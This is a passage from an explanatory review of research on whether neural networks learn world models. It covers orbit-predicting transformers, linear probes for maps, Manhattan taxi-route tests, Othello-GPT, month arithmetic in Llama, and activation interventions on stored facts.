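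Liu and colleagues fitted linear probes to the token embeddings of the trained transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released. These embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent the bins. Gurnee and Tegmark made the same kind of measurement, but for cities instead of positions in a solar system. R² was about 0.86 for both coordinates. A circular orbit, drawn as the embeddings represent it, broke up into four fuzzy clouds, one for each quarter of the circle.

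For coordinates spread evenly between −50 and 50 AU, an R² of 0.86 leaves a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker", because a network can't calculate a force that depends on distance if it can't work out the distance.

That conclusion is a little too strong. The same transformer predicts positions almost perfectly, so it must recover fine differences between bins somewhere in its computation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it might store the map in a form that a linear probe can't read. The transformer may therefore have the information even though their measurement shows that it doesn't start with an accurate linear map, and the lack of one would make distances harder to calculate.

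To see when a good map does form, they trained small transformers on simple sine waves, again sorted into bins. With D training tokens and V bins, the share of variance that the probe failed to account for was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the unexplained share by about 2.5, and doubling the data divides it by about 2.2, so finer bins need more data to produce an equally good map. Using more than about eight numbers to represent each token didn't help further. With 7,000 bins, the gains from more data also slowed as the training set approached 100 million tokens. Cutting the number of bins to 128 helped much more, but over the range that Vafa and colleagues used, each bin would then be nearly 0.8 AU wide.

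Instead of tokens, the network can take the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues tried this and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues trace the problem to small errors that build up as the network generates an orbit, because it uses each prediction as input for the next step. The simulated planet often fell into its sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, networks that used ordinary numbers outperformed the best token-based ones at every training set size tested.

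### Ellipses or forces

Even with these changes, Newton's law didn't appear. Liu and colleagues' networks could use up to 100 earlier positions, and linear probes showed that they represented the planet's elliptical orbit very accurately. The probes recovered the ellipse's long and short axes and a vector that points along the long axis and grows with the orbit's eccentricity. The networks apparently fitted a curve to the positions so far and continued it, which Liu and colleagues call a Keplerian model.

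They then restricted the network to the two latest positions. Two points are too few for fitting an ellipse by its shape alone, but they contain approximately the planet's position and velocity, which is all that Newton's mechanics needs. The probe results reversed:

| Earlier positions available | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

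Liu and colleagues describe the network with two positions as Newtonian. At intermediate lengths, the networks changed steadily from one kind to the other.

A short calculation shows why the restriction has this effect. If Δ is the time between observations, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δ) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δ) + Δ² a(t)

Suppose a planet moves at speed 1 on a circle of radius 1, with Δ = 0.2. Its present position is (1, 0) and its previous one was (0.980, −0.199). A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The acceleration is 1 towards the star, so the last term subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate and gives (0.980, 0.199), correct to three decimal places. The other two terms are simple sums of the inputs, so the acceleration is the only difficult thing the network has to compute.

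This makes the force representation plausible but less impressive. The formula can be rearranged to give the acceleration as a weighted sum of two inputs and the output. A linear probe could therefore find a good approximation to the force in any layer that contains all three, regardless of how the network made its prediction. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's condition for an emergent world model is meant to exclude quantities that are this easy to read from the output.

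The network's law is also narrower than Newton's. Liu and colleagues gave every star the same mass, so two positions are enough to determine the next one. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, where the stars' masses differ, the same two positions can lead to different third positions, and a network would need at least three to estimate the star's pull. Kepler's third law builds the Sun's mass into its units, and this "Newtonian" network similarly has the star's mass fixed in its parameters. The experiment gives no evidence that it could predict orbits around a heavier star.

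The Keplerian networks predicted long stretches of orbit more accurately than the Newtonian network, because noise in a single position matters less when there are many others to fit. Anyone who chose between the networks by their predictions on this data would therefore have chosen a Keplerian one, which does not represent forces.

### A map can be necessary without being evidence

These experiments separate the map from the law more cleanly than any study of cities can, because the networks receive coordinates as numbers. Their input is already a perfect map, and a linear probe would score an R² of 1 before any training. The network given two earlier positions represents forces most accurately, while the network given 100 represents ellipses. Both start from the same perfect map, so we can't use the map's quality to infer which rule a network has learned.

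A network still needs some map to use a law that depends on distance. Without usable information about where the planets are, it couldn't calculate gravity, so a missing map would be strong evidence that it doesn't use the law. But an accurate map doesn't show that it does. Similarly, Llama-2 would need positions to work out how long a flight takes or which cities a storm will reach next, but a high R² for latitude and longitude doesn't show that it can do either. It is also unclear whether Llama-2-7B has even a single map suitable for such calculations, because a linear probe of the model did not generalize to a continent it was not fitted on.

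### Whether the data require gravity

It may be unfair to blame a network for not learning a law that its data didn't require. Although Vafa and colleagues describe their simulations as Newtonian, they produced the orbits by solving an equation of Kepler's. If a planet was closest to its star at time zero, its orbit has a long half-axis a and an eccentricity e, and T is the length of its year, then its position at time t comes from

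2πt / T = E − e sin E

x = a(cos E − e),  y = a√(1 − e²) sin E

The program calculates T from the size of the orbit and the mass of the star, solves the first equation for the angle E, and puts E into the other two. It never calculates a force, but it gives the same positions as Newton's law for a star and one small planet. A network could therefore reproduce the program perfectly without computing any forces.

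*When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) shows that data can leave even the force law undetermined. It compares gravity, which weakens with the square of the distance, with a force that grows in proportion to distance, like the pull of a spring. In suitable units, both produce an acceleration of 1 at radius 1. An object that starts there with a sideways speed of 1 follows the same circle under either force. A perfect recording of this motion, however long, gives no reason to prefer one law to the other.

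Releasing the object from rest at radius 2 can distinguish the two laws, whereas no number of recordings of the circular orbit would do better than chance. The object accelerates inwards at 1/4 under gravity and at 2 under the spring-like force, so after 0.4 units of time the two predicted distances differ by about 0.138. If each distance measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, an observer can identify the right law about 75 per cent of the time from one release, and more than 98 per cent of the time from the average of ten.

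The simulated solar systems of Vafa and colleagues are more informative than a single circular orbit because they rule out a spring-like force. Such a force also produces ellipses, but the centre of attraction is in the middle instead of at one focus, and every orbit takes the same time whatever its size. The data do not determine whether a learner should describe the motion by forces or by ellipses, because both descriptions give the same result for every orbit in the data.

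Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law of gravity would give different predictions if the planets noticeably pulled on one another. Astronomers found Neptune in 1846 because Uranus had strayed from its expected path and Urbain Le Verrier had calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this. He could not have done so with Kepler's ellipses alone. Vafa and colleagues omitted such interactions because they are small. Their extra experiment with bodies of similar mass doesn't test them either, since two bodies that attract only each other still move in ellipses. A force law would be much more useful to a network trained on three or more bodies with strong mutual attraction.

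When several descriptions fit the data, which one a model learns depends on the model. Restricting a network to two positions is one way to influence the outcome. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure* (2026) goes further by building general physical structure into the network, such as a separate component for energy lost to friction. It reports that unconstrained models couldn't infer the true dynamics from trajectories alone, while the added structure made the remaining physics identifiable. Vafa and colleagues also cite a 2023 study that recovered the law of gravity from orbital data using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. These results show that networks can learn a force law, but their success depended partly on structure that people chose.

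### Missing knowledge or missing access

Another possibility is that the original transformer represents something like a force, but a small amount of fine-tuning doesn't use it. Vafa and colleagues measured what the network learns easily from a few examples, which may differ from what its activations contain. Liu and colleagues probed that transformer only for positions in its token embeddings, so their results don't show whether it represents a force.

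Experiments on video models show how hard the two explanations are to separate. *PhysEditWorld* (2026) tested a model that generates video from a description, including the strength of gravity. Before fine-tuning, objects in its videos barely accelerated at any of three settings, from a quarter of normal gravity to ten times normal. After fine-tuning on suitable examples, objects accelerated more under stronger gravity, and a score for this ordering rose from 33.3 to 100 per cent in a representative test case. The improvement could mean that the training gave the model access to something it had already learned about falling, or that it taught the model a new connection.

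Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, found a case where a network represented a conserved quantity but did not keep it constant in its predictions. He trained three copies of DreamerV3, a network that predicts what happens next in a video, on a swinging pendulum without friction, whose total energy stays constant. He then searched the activations, without using physical labels, for a quantity that stayed constant during each swing and differed between swings. In all three networks, he found one whose correlation with the energy was between 0.967 and 0.975. The same search found nothing comparable in networks trained on a pendulum with friction, which loses energy.

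This quantity stayed nearly constant while the networks received real video, but it drifted when they had to continue a swing without new images. When Bao corrected the activations at every step to keep the quantity at its starting value, prediction errors fell by about 3 per cent. Random corrections of the same kind usually made predictions much worse, although a few worked better than the energy correction for one of the three networks. The effect is small, but it shows that bad predictions don't prove that a network lacks the relevant physical quantity.

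Bao's controls are also a reason to be cautious about the force representations that Liu and colleagues found. He ran the same search on six untrained networks, and in one of them he found a quantity that correlated with the energy at 0.908. A network with random parameters can preserve enough of its input that a physical quantity can be read from it. Liu and colleagues compared networks given different numbers of earlier positions, which is a useful control, but a comparison with untrained networks would test how much of the score comes from learning.

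If the access explanation is right, a transformer may still contain something related to force, but it hasn't learned gravity in the sense that matters here. Newton's law is valuable because people can apply it to questions they hadn't considered. A network that predicts orbits but can't use what it has learned to predict forces, even when given examples of them, lacks that ability. Vafa told MIT that "even for something like basic mechanics" there is a long way to go.

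### Testing outside the training range

Neither orbit study tested whether its networks could predict orbits outside the range of their training data. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would do this better than a Keplerian one.

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video models on simulated balls that roll, fall and collide, then showed them the first three frames of new videos. For a ball rolling at constant speed, the largest model tested on all three kinds of motion had a velocity error of 0.012 within the training range, close to the measurement error of 0.010. Outside the range of speeds and sizes it had trained on, the error was 0.427, and neither more data nor larger models reliably reduced it. When the training videos contained only slow and fast balls, a ball of medium speed tended to speed up or slow down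 until it matched one of the two groups. When the gap between the groups was smaller, the models predicted medium speeds correctly. They also did much better on new combinations of familiar objects. As the number of combinations in training rose from 6 to 60, the share of videos that people judged physically implausible fell from 67 to 10 per cent. In one test, a model trained on red balls and blue squares turned every blue ball into a square. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the most similar training examples instead of learning general rules.

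Later work has mostly found the same pattern in more varied systems. *ACWM-Phys* (2026) tested models that predict video from a sequence of actions, such as pushing cubes or pouring water, in eight simulated environments. The models did well within the training distribution and consistently worse outside it, especially with cloth and other materials that change shape. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) compared five network designs on eight kinds of physical system. Larger models, earlier training on other data and more complex examples each helped in some conditions, but none made the networks reliable outside the training distribution.

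## Compositional structure: rules that act on a map

Kang and colleagues' video models did much better on new combinations of familiar objects than on unfamiliar speeds. Success with new combinations can be evidence that a system has learned a rule, provided the system keeps its stored facts separate from the operations it applies to them.

A representation has compositional structure if its parts combine through operations that work on any of them. In a map of cities, the parts are the cities' positions, and one such operation is the formula for the distance between two cities. Others give the direction from one city to another, the area of the triangle formed by three cities, or whether the line between one pair of cities crosses the line between another pair.

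Davis proposed testing Llama-2's map in this way, by asking the model how far a misplaced city is from a correctly placed one. A linear probe tests less because it reads one position at a time, and the researcher has to combine the positions.

Operations can also form chains. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Write q·a for the intersection that a driver reaches from q by making the move a, such as "north". The result of two moves is then

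q·(ab) = (q·a)·b

and repeating this step gives the end of any route, however long. A table with one route for every start and destination would need about 21 million entries. A street map used in this way has a state, an action and a next state, so it has dynamics. But each street remains a separate fact, and knowing all of them is no help in Chicago.

### New cities on a learned map

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested directly whether several operations share one map. He trained small transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities, identifying each city by an arbitrary code and never giving its coordinates. The training data contained only answers, such as the distance between cities 0865 and 4879 being 769. The seven tasks covered distances, angles, compass directions, triangle areas, perimeters, whether a point lies inside a shape, and whether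 two line segments cross.

Linear probes could recover the coordinates from most networks trained on a single task, although the tasks produced quite different arrangements. Training on distances produced thread-like shapes, while training on angles produced a surface. Networks trained on two or three tasks had much more similar representations, even when they shared no task. In the network trained on all seven tasks, plotting the strongest patterns in the activations, without using a probe, produced something that looked like a world map.

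Results on the crossing task also suggest a shared map. No network learned the task when trained on it alone, but every network learned it when Park added any one of the other tasks. He speculates that the other task supplied the positions needed for the crossing task.

Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, which he called Atlantis. He fine-tuned the seven-task network on 100,000 examples of one task that involved these cities, mixed with some of the original data and a few examples of the other tasks. If the network had one map and seven operations that act on it, learning the new cities through one task should have been enough for it to do the other six with them. On a flat map, a city's distances to three known cities that don't lie on a line determine its position, and the answers to the other tasks follow from that position.

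Fine-tuning on angles helped the network use the new Atlantis cities in all the other tasks, but fine-tuning on distances helped only with distances. When Park combined distances with another task, the network often did worse than after fine-tuning on the other task alone. A probe fitted on ordinary cities also misplaced the new ones by nearly ten times as much when the fine-tuning data included distances. A network trained with Atlantis from the start placed its cities as accurately as any others, so their location in the ocean wasn't the cause.

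The distance examples contained enough information to locate the new cities, so the network must have stored that information where its other operations don't use it. Park's networks are small and their world is artificial, and he doesn't know what makes distance different. But the experiment shows that a network can apply many operations to the same map and still fail to add a new place to it.

### Six months after August

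Language models also have to combine positions on a timeline. Word statistics can explain why a model arranges months in a circle, but not how it works out which month comes six months after August. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B using sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a small number of active components. They then intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models were adding days or months, and concluded that the circles were the basic unit of the computation.

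In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8, as if August were the number 8, and then converting 14 to February. It does not turn August six steps around the circle of months, which would be similar to what Nanda and colleagues' small network does on its 113-hour clock.

To show this, they found the part of the activations that carries the result and copied it from one prompt to another. When they copied it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered "February", and this worked about as often as the model answered ordinary month questions correctly. When they copied it from a month question into an addition problem, the model answered with the sum from the month question, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases. At this stage the model still distinguished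 3 from 15, although both correspond to March.

The same 28 neurons in one layer contribute to sums of numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent.

The circle may still matter. Feucht and colleagues also found a circle at the word for the starting month, and another for the answer in later layers. The model could take the number 8 from the first circle and use the second to produce "February", in which case changing either would change the answer. But the circle alone would have suggested the wrong operation.

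An addition procedure that works for four kinds of quantity is better evidence of a general rule than a separate rotation for each would be. The model is less reliable at converting the sum back to a month. For intervals of up to a year, it answered 82 per cent of month questions correctly, and most of its errors came when the answer fell in the following year. Among the month questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the transferred activations still gave the correct sum 63 per cent of the time.

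### Taxi rides through Manhattan

For a route, the operation has to work many times in a row, and each step depends on the last. In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on rides consisting of a start, a destination, a series of compass directions and an end marker. They took the pick-up and drop-off points from New York taxi records and constructed three sets of rides from the street map. One set used shortest paths, another used shortest paths after random changes to street lengths to imitate traffic, and the third used random walks.

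All three networks did well by the usual measures. When given a start and destination they hadn't seen together, they produced a valid route 96 to 99 per cent of the time. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path in 97 per cent of cases.

Vafa and colleagues use a variant of the game Connect Four to explain why legal moves can be weak evidence of a world model. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time because columns fill up only near the end.

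They therefore tested longer continuations, using a result from the theory of formal languages called the Myhill–Nerode theorem. If two states are really different, some sequence of moves is possible from one and impossible from the other. This leads to two tests:

- **Compression.** Two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination, must allow the same continuations. The test samples up to 30 continuations after one route. The network fails if any of them contains a turn that it gives a probability below 1 per cent after the other route.
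- **Distinction.** Two routes that reach different intersections, or have different destinations, must allow different continuations. Recall is the share of the truly distinguishing continuations that the network recognises. Precision is the share of the differences it makes that are real.

A score of 1 is perfect in every column of this table.

| Rides used for training | Legal next turns | Intersection found by a linear probe | Compression | Distinction (precision, recall) |
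|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35, 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37, 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99, 1.00 |

The network trained on random walks scores 1 on compression when the test covers only the next turn, but 0.5 when it covers whole continuations. Its errors therefore appear only when it has to apply the map repeatedly.

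Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by each network's routes. They started from the true intersections, drew a real street whenever a route allowed it, and added a false one only when the route was otherwise impossible. Even so, the map from the random-walk network contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. As a control, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. The resulting map was much closer to the real map of Manhattan, so the network's mistakes were not just isolated slips.

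The last test introduced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the network's turn with a random legal one, and the network had to find its way from there. All streets stayed open. The table shows the percentage of rides that were still valid.

| Rides used for training | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
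| Shortest paths with traffic | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The one per cent chance of disturbance applies to every turn. The shortest-path training rides contain about 38 turns on average, so roughly 32 per cent of such rides would have at least one turn replaced. About 31 per cent of the rides failed. A single unexpected turn therefore seems to have been enough to make this network fail in most cases, as we would expect if it had learned good routes without learning how the streets connect.

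The random-walk network, by contrast, was trained on rides that wandered in all directions, and it recovered from detours even when they replaced half its turns. The variety of the routes probably explains this difference better than the amount of training data does. The rides with simulated traffic supplied 14 times as many tokens as the plain shortest paths and trained a much larger network, but that network did no better than the one trained on shortest paths.

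### A faithful map that fails in use

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the true street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) argue in *World Modeling in Transformers* that the random-walk network's map is accurate, but that the network sometimes fails to track its position on it.

They looked for a pattern of activations for each intersection. For 99.6 per cent of the intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the activations at least 90 per cent of the time. To test whether the network also represents streets, they fitted a linear probe for each direction of travel to predict the pattern for the next intersection. The probes identified the correct pattern for 89 per cent of legal moves from intersections not used in fitting. This is close to a direct test of the operation q·a, and a single probe for "north" works at intersections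 all over the map.

The network also uses these patterns. Beckmann and colleagues tested cases where the taxi was one move from its destination. They changed the network's internal representation of the taxi's position to that of another intersection, also one move from the destination but in a different direction. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the network chose the move that would have been right from the new position. It never chose that move without the change, and it chose it in only 8 per cent of cases when they used random intersections instead.

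The network encodes the direction to the goal separately from the legal moves, in a circular representation that Beckmann and colleagues call a compass. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal moves but rarely reached distant goals. When they fixed it to point north, the taxi went north.

They could also read the latitude and longitude of the intersections from this network, with an R² of 0.988, but they did not show that the network uses these coordinates. The result most like Gurnee and Tegmark's map therefore has the least evidence of a role in navigation, which relies on the patterns for intersections and the compass.

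Beckmann and colleagues attribute the errors to overlap between the patterns that represent intersections. The patterns for about 4,500 intersections share a space of about 250 dimensions, so a weak signal for the right intersection can activate the pattern for a wrong one. This happens mostly late in a ride when the goal is still far away. Such situations made up 0.1 per cent of the training data but 5.4 per cent of the moves in a repeat of the test used to reconstruct the map. Strengthening the signal for the right intersection raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

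They also question what the compression test measures. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined that led to the same intersection, the network had the right location after both routes. It still failed the test on 94 pairs because the continuations led to unfamiliar situations where it later got the location wrong. This is a good reason not to treat a low score as proof of an incoherent map. But strengthening the signal raised the compression score only from 0.52 to 0.69, so either the repair was incomplete or the network has other faults. And a map that works only on familiar journeys is less useful than one that follows the rule q·(ab) = (q·a)·b, which holds for journeys of any length.

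The reply does not hold for the networks trained on shortest paths. The plain shortest-path network was the best at finding short routes but had one of the poorest maps. By the same measure, it had a reliable pattern for only 13 per cent of intersections, and the probes found the right next intersection for 24 per cent of moves.

Changing the training objective can help too. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. This objective directly rewards learning which street leads where, and they report a compression score of 0.71 on the taxi rides. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression and greater robustness to detours from training on several future turns at once.

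### Othello as a middle case

In the board game Othello, every move changes the board, whereas the streets of Manhattan stay the same while the taxi moves. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight grid. A move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Othello falls between a map and a law because the board at any moment is a static map with 64 positions, but updating it requires a rule that works the same way all over the board.

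Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only the list of squares played, with no board, colours or rules. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. When they chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate rose only to 0.02 per cent. The network could not have memorised the missing games, although some of their board positions also arise from other openings.

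Li and colleagues then used probes to find the board. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20 per cent of squares, hardly better than on an untrained network. A small neural network used as a probe was wrong about only 1.7 per cent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that linear probes work almost perfectly if they are trained to distinguish the player's own discs from the opponent's instead of black from white (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023).

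The difference arises because a disc's colour is the product of two variables. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The colour is then m × t, with 1 for black and −1 for white. No weighted sum of m and t can give this product, because a black disc has either m = t = 1 or m = t = −1, while a white disc has m and t of opposite signs. The network represented the whole board in terms of m, but the original linear probes were trained to detect colour.

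To test whether the network uses its representation of the board, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, for example a white disc on E6 as black. The predicted legal moves changed to match the altered board. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, achieved nearly perfect edits with linear probes. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, also found that the linear representation influences the network's moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and report that all of them learned similar features of the board.

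These interventions are much stronger evidence than the city probes. The moves depend on a board that the network computes, and changing one disc has the right consequences for several squares at once. But the interventions test only the step from a board to its legal moves, not how the network computes the board.

### One rule or many

The rule for turning over discs is short and applies to every square and all eight directions. A network could learn it once, or it could learn a separate version for each part of the board. For example, one local version might be that when a player who holds C4 takes A4, an opposing disc on B4 flips. Enough of these local rules would cover the whole game.

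*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, found many independent rules of this local kind in Othello-GPT. The report could not rule out that the network also has a single compact algorithm, but considered it unlikely. One reader replied that such a collection of rules may be close to the best that this type of network can do. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, and copying a rule for each place may be no harder than building a general procedure and applying it everywhere. The collection gives the right answers on this board, but none of it would work on a larger one. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept that a world model may explain only part of a network's behaviour and that brittle heuristics may explain the rest.

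The taxi study also applied its tests to Othello. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, so it almost always allowed the same moves after different openings that led to the same board. A network trained on championship games scored 0.00. When the researchers replaced 10 per cent of each network's moves with other legal ones, only 5 per cent of the championship network's games remained valid, compared with 97 per cent for the network trained on random games.

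*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from the Othello and Manhattan results that a model recovers the structure of the world as far as its training data require. This fits the taxi networks well. The Othello comparison is less clear because the training data included about 180 times as many random games as championship games, so either the amount or the variety of the data could explain the difference.

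Even networks trained on 20 million random games may not use the board for a new task. In the 2025 paper that tested transformers on orbits, Vafa and colleagues also applied their inductive bias probe to Othello, where the task was to learn a random label of 0 or 1 for each board. On scales where 1 is perfect, the transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike, no better than the 0.71 of a transformer with no Othello training. It scored 0.62 for telling different boards apart, which was worse than the other transformer's 0.84.

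The pattern of errors suggests why. Different boards can have the same legal moves, and all the networks gave more similar answers for such boards than for boards with different legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to predict the board itself, the predicted board was often wrong in places but still had exactly the right set of legal moves. The networks had recovered enough of the board to get the next move right.

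A network can group states by their legal moves and still have a complete map, as the random-walk taxi network does. Beckmann and colleagues found that intersections with the same legal moves have similar patterns, which makes confusing them less harmful. During training, a smaller version of the network learned the groups first and the individual intersections later. A similar order of learning could explain how Othello-GPT has both an accurate board and a weak inductive bias. Fine-tuning on a small dataset may pick up the legal moves, which training made most useful, before it picks up the details of the board.

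## Counterfactual consistency: whether the consequences of a change follow

When researchers changed one disc in Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, the legal moves it predicted changed to match. Counterfactual consistency requires that, for any supposed change, whatever depends on it also changes and everything else stays the same.

When one fact changes, how much else has to change depends on how a system stores its knowledge. Changing one distance in a table leaves the other entries unchanged, while moving a city on a map changes its distances to all the other cities. Changing the exponent in Newton's law of gravitation from 2 to 2.1 changes every orbit. If the Sun's pull at Earth's distance stayed the same, a planet four times as far out would take about 8.6 years to orbit instead of 8. Orbits would also no longer close, and the long axis of an ellipse like Earth's would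 rotate by about 19 degrees a year.

Researchers have tested language models for counterfactual consistency by changing their activations, editing facts stored in their parameters, and describing a different world in the prompt. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### Setting a time neuron by hand

Gurnee and Tegmark searched Llama-2 for individual neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as their probes. One neuron in layer 19 of the 7-billion-parameter model correlates at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts saying that a work by a named creator "was written in 19", so that the next token had to be the decade. They held the neuron at a series of fixed values while the model processed the prompt, and used nine other neurons from the same layer as a control. Adjusting this neuron was enough to change the predicted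 decade for a famous song, a film and a book.

The neuron therefore affects what the model writes about dates. But the experiment covered only the next token, and a neuron that merely made higher digits more likely after "19" would produce the same result. The evidence for a timeline would be stronger if moving a song from the 1970s to the 1990s also changed the model's answers about which albums came before it or how old the singer was.

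Gurnee and Tegmark also switched off two space neurons and two time neurons, one at a time, and for each neuron listed the ten passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For one of the space neurons, all ten passages were about climate, and in seven of them the next token was a code for a type of tropical climate. In the worst case, the model gave the correct code only about an eighth of its previous probability.

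This is interesting because climate depends on position. However, ten passages picked for their large effects are weak evidence. A neuron that only marked places as tropical would produce the same list without representing latitude on a scale. Switching a neuron off also doesn't test whether the model would predict colder winters for a town moved north.

### Moving Tokyo to Buenos Aires

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tried to change the locations of cities as represented in two small language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They trained probes to predict a city's coordinates from the activations for its name, then adjusted those activations in small steps to move the prediction closer to the city's true position or further from it.

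For the first test, they trained a separate classifier to predict a city's country from the network's last layer. With GPT-Neo, the classifier became more accurate when they moved cities towards their true positions and less accurate when they moved them away. Random changes to the activations made no difference, so the effect depends on the direction of the change.

Moving Tokyo to the coordinates of Buenos Aires raised the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered its scores for Japan, China and South Korea, but the changes were too small to alter its answer.

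Chen and colleagues then had GPT-Neo itself complete sentences saying that a city "is located in the country of". Eighty steps towards the true position raised its accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, whereas eighty steps away reduced it almost to zero. They suggest that the gain was small because the model was already close to the best it could do. That may be right, but the collapse could have occurred because a large enough push in a harmful direction spoils the activations, and they report no random control for this test. The tiny improvement, which held over 100 repetitions, is therefore more informative than the collapse.

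These results are evidence against Marcus's suspicion that the correlation with location plays no part in what a model does. They are much weaker evidence for a map, because Chen and colleagues checked only one consequence, the country. Barenholtz's comparison showed that country alone accounts for most of a probe's success, and a network with a label for each country might respond to the adjustments in the same way. If the network had a map, moving Tokyo to Buenos Aires should also put Tokyo near Montevideo and far from Osaka, and give it winter in July.

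### Birth years and other numbers

Heinzerling and Inui (2024) did check for further consequences in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*. They looked for directions in a model's activations that predict its own answers to questions about birth years, death years, populations, elevations, latitudes and longitudes. They then pushed the activations along these directions and recorded how the answers changed.

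Llama 2 13B correctly answers that the philosopher Karl Popper was born in 1902. Pushing along one of the birth-year directions produced answers from 1880 to 2012, almost always in the right order. Pushing along the population direction worked less well. For Zittau, a German town, the answers rose from 40,000 to 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the Earth.

Heinzerling and Inui measured the effect by the rank correlation between the size of the push and the number in the answer, which averaged 0.85 for the properties they were trying to change. Pushing along the birth-year direction also changed death years, with a correlation of 0.68. This could be the consistency that a world model should have, because people born later generally die later.

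However, the average for properties they weren't trying to change was 0.58, even though many pairs of properties have no such connection. The gap was even smaller in the 7-billion-parameter model, where the averages were 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for the others. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that different properties partly share a general scale from small to large. Much of the change in death years may come from this scale rather than from anything the model has learned about human lifespans.

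They do not establish whether the model uses these positions to compare people, for example to decide whether Popper or Einstein was born first. Testing this would be the date equivalent of Davis's test with misplaced cities.

### What a successful intervention can show

If changing a representation changes the output in the predicted way, the network uses that representation. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, studied verb bias, the tendency of a verb to appear in one sentence structure more than another. Changing the activations that represent this bias shifted the structures the model produced. The same activations also contained an error signal that could in principle drive learning from the prompt, but the model's output didn't depend on it.

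The effect of an intervention can also depend on the prompt. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), an intervention had opposite effects on answers to questions about chakras depending on whether the prompt was empty or contained a long conversation on the subject. A successful intervention in one setting therefore doesn't establish what a representation does in general.

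Whether an intervention shows that a representation encodes a law depends on how far its effects spread, not just on whether it works everywhere. If someone overwrites Popper's birth year in a table, a program that looks it up there will give a different answer, but this shows only that the program reads the table. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports some spread. It identifies three dimensions in a model's activations that represent where objects are, and changes an object's position along them. This changed the model's answers about spatial relations, in all 100 attempts for "above" but less often for some other relations. Such changes follow from geometry, as they do on a map, and don't involve any rule for how objects move.

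### Rewriting a stored fact

Knowledge editing methods change a model's parameters, rather than its activations, so that it gives a new answer to one question without being retrained from scratch. Their main purpose is to correct errors and keep models up to date, but an edit can also test consistency. If a model has been edited to place Rome in France, it should place the Colosseum there too.

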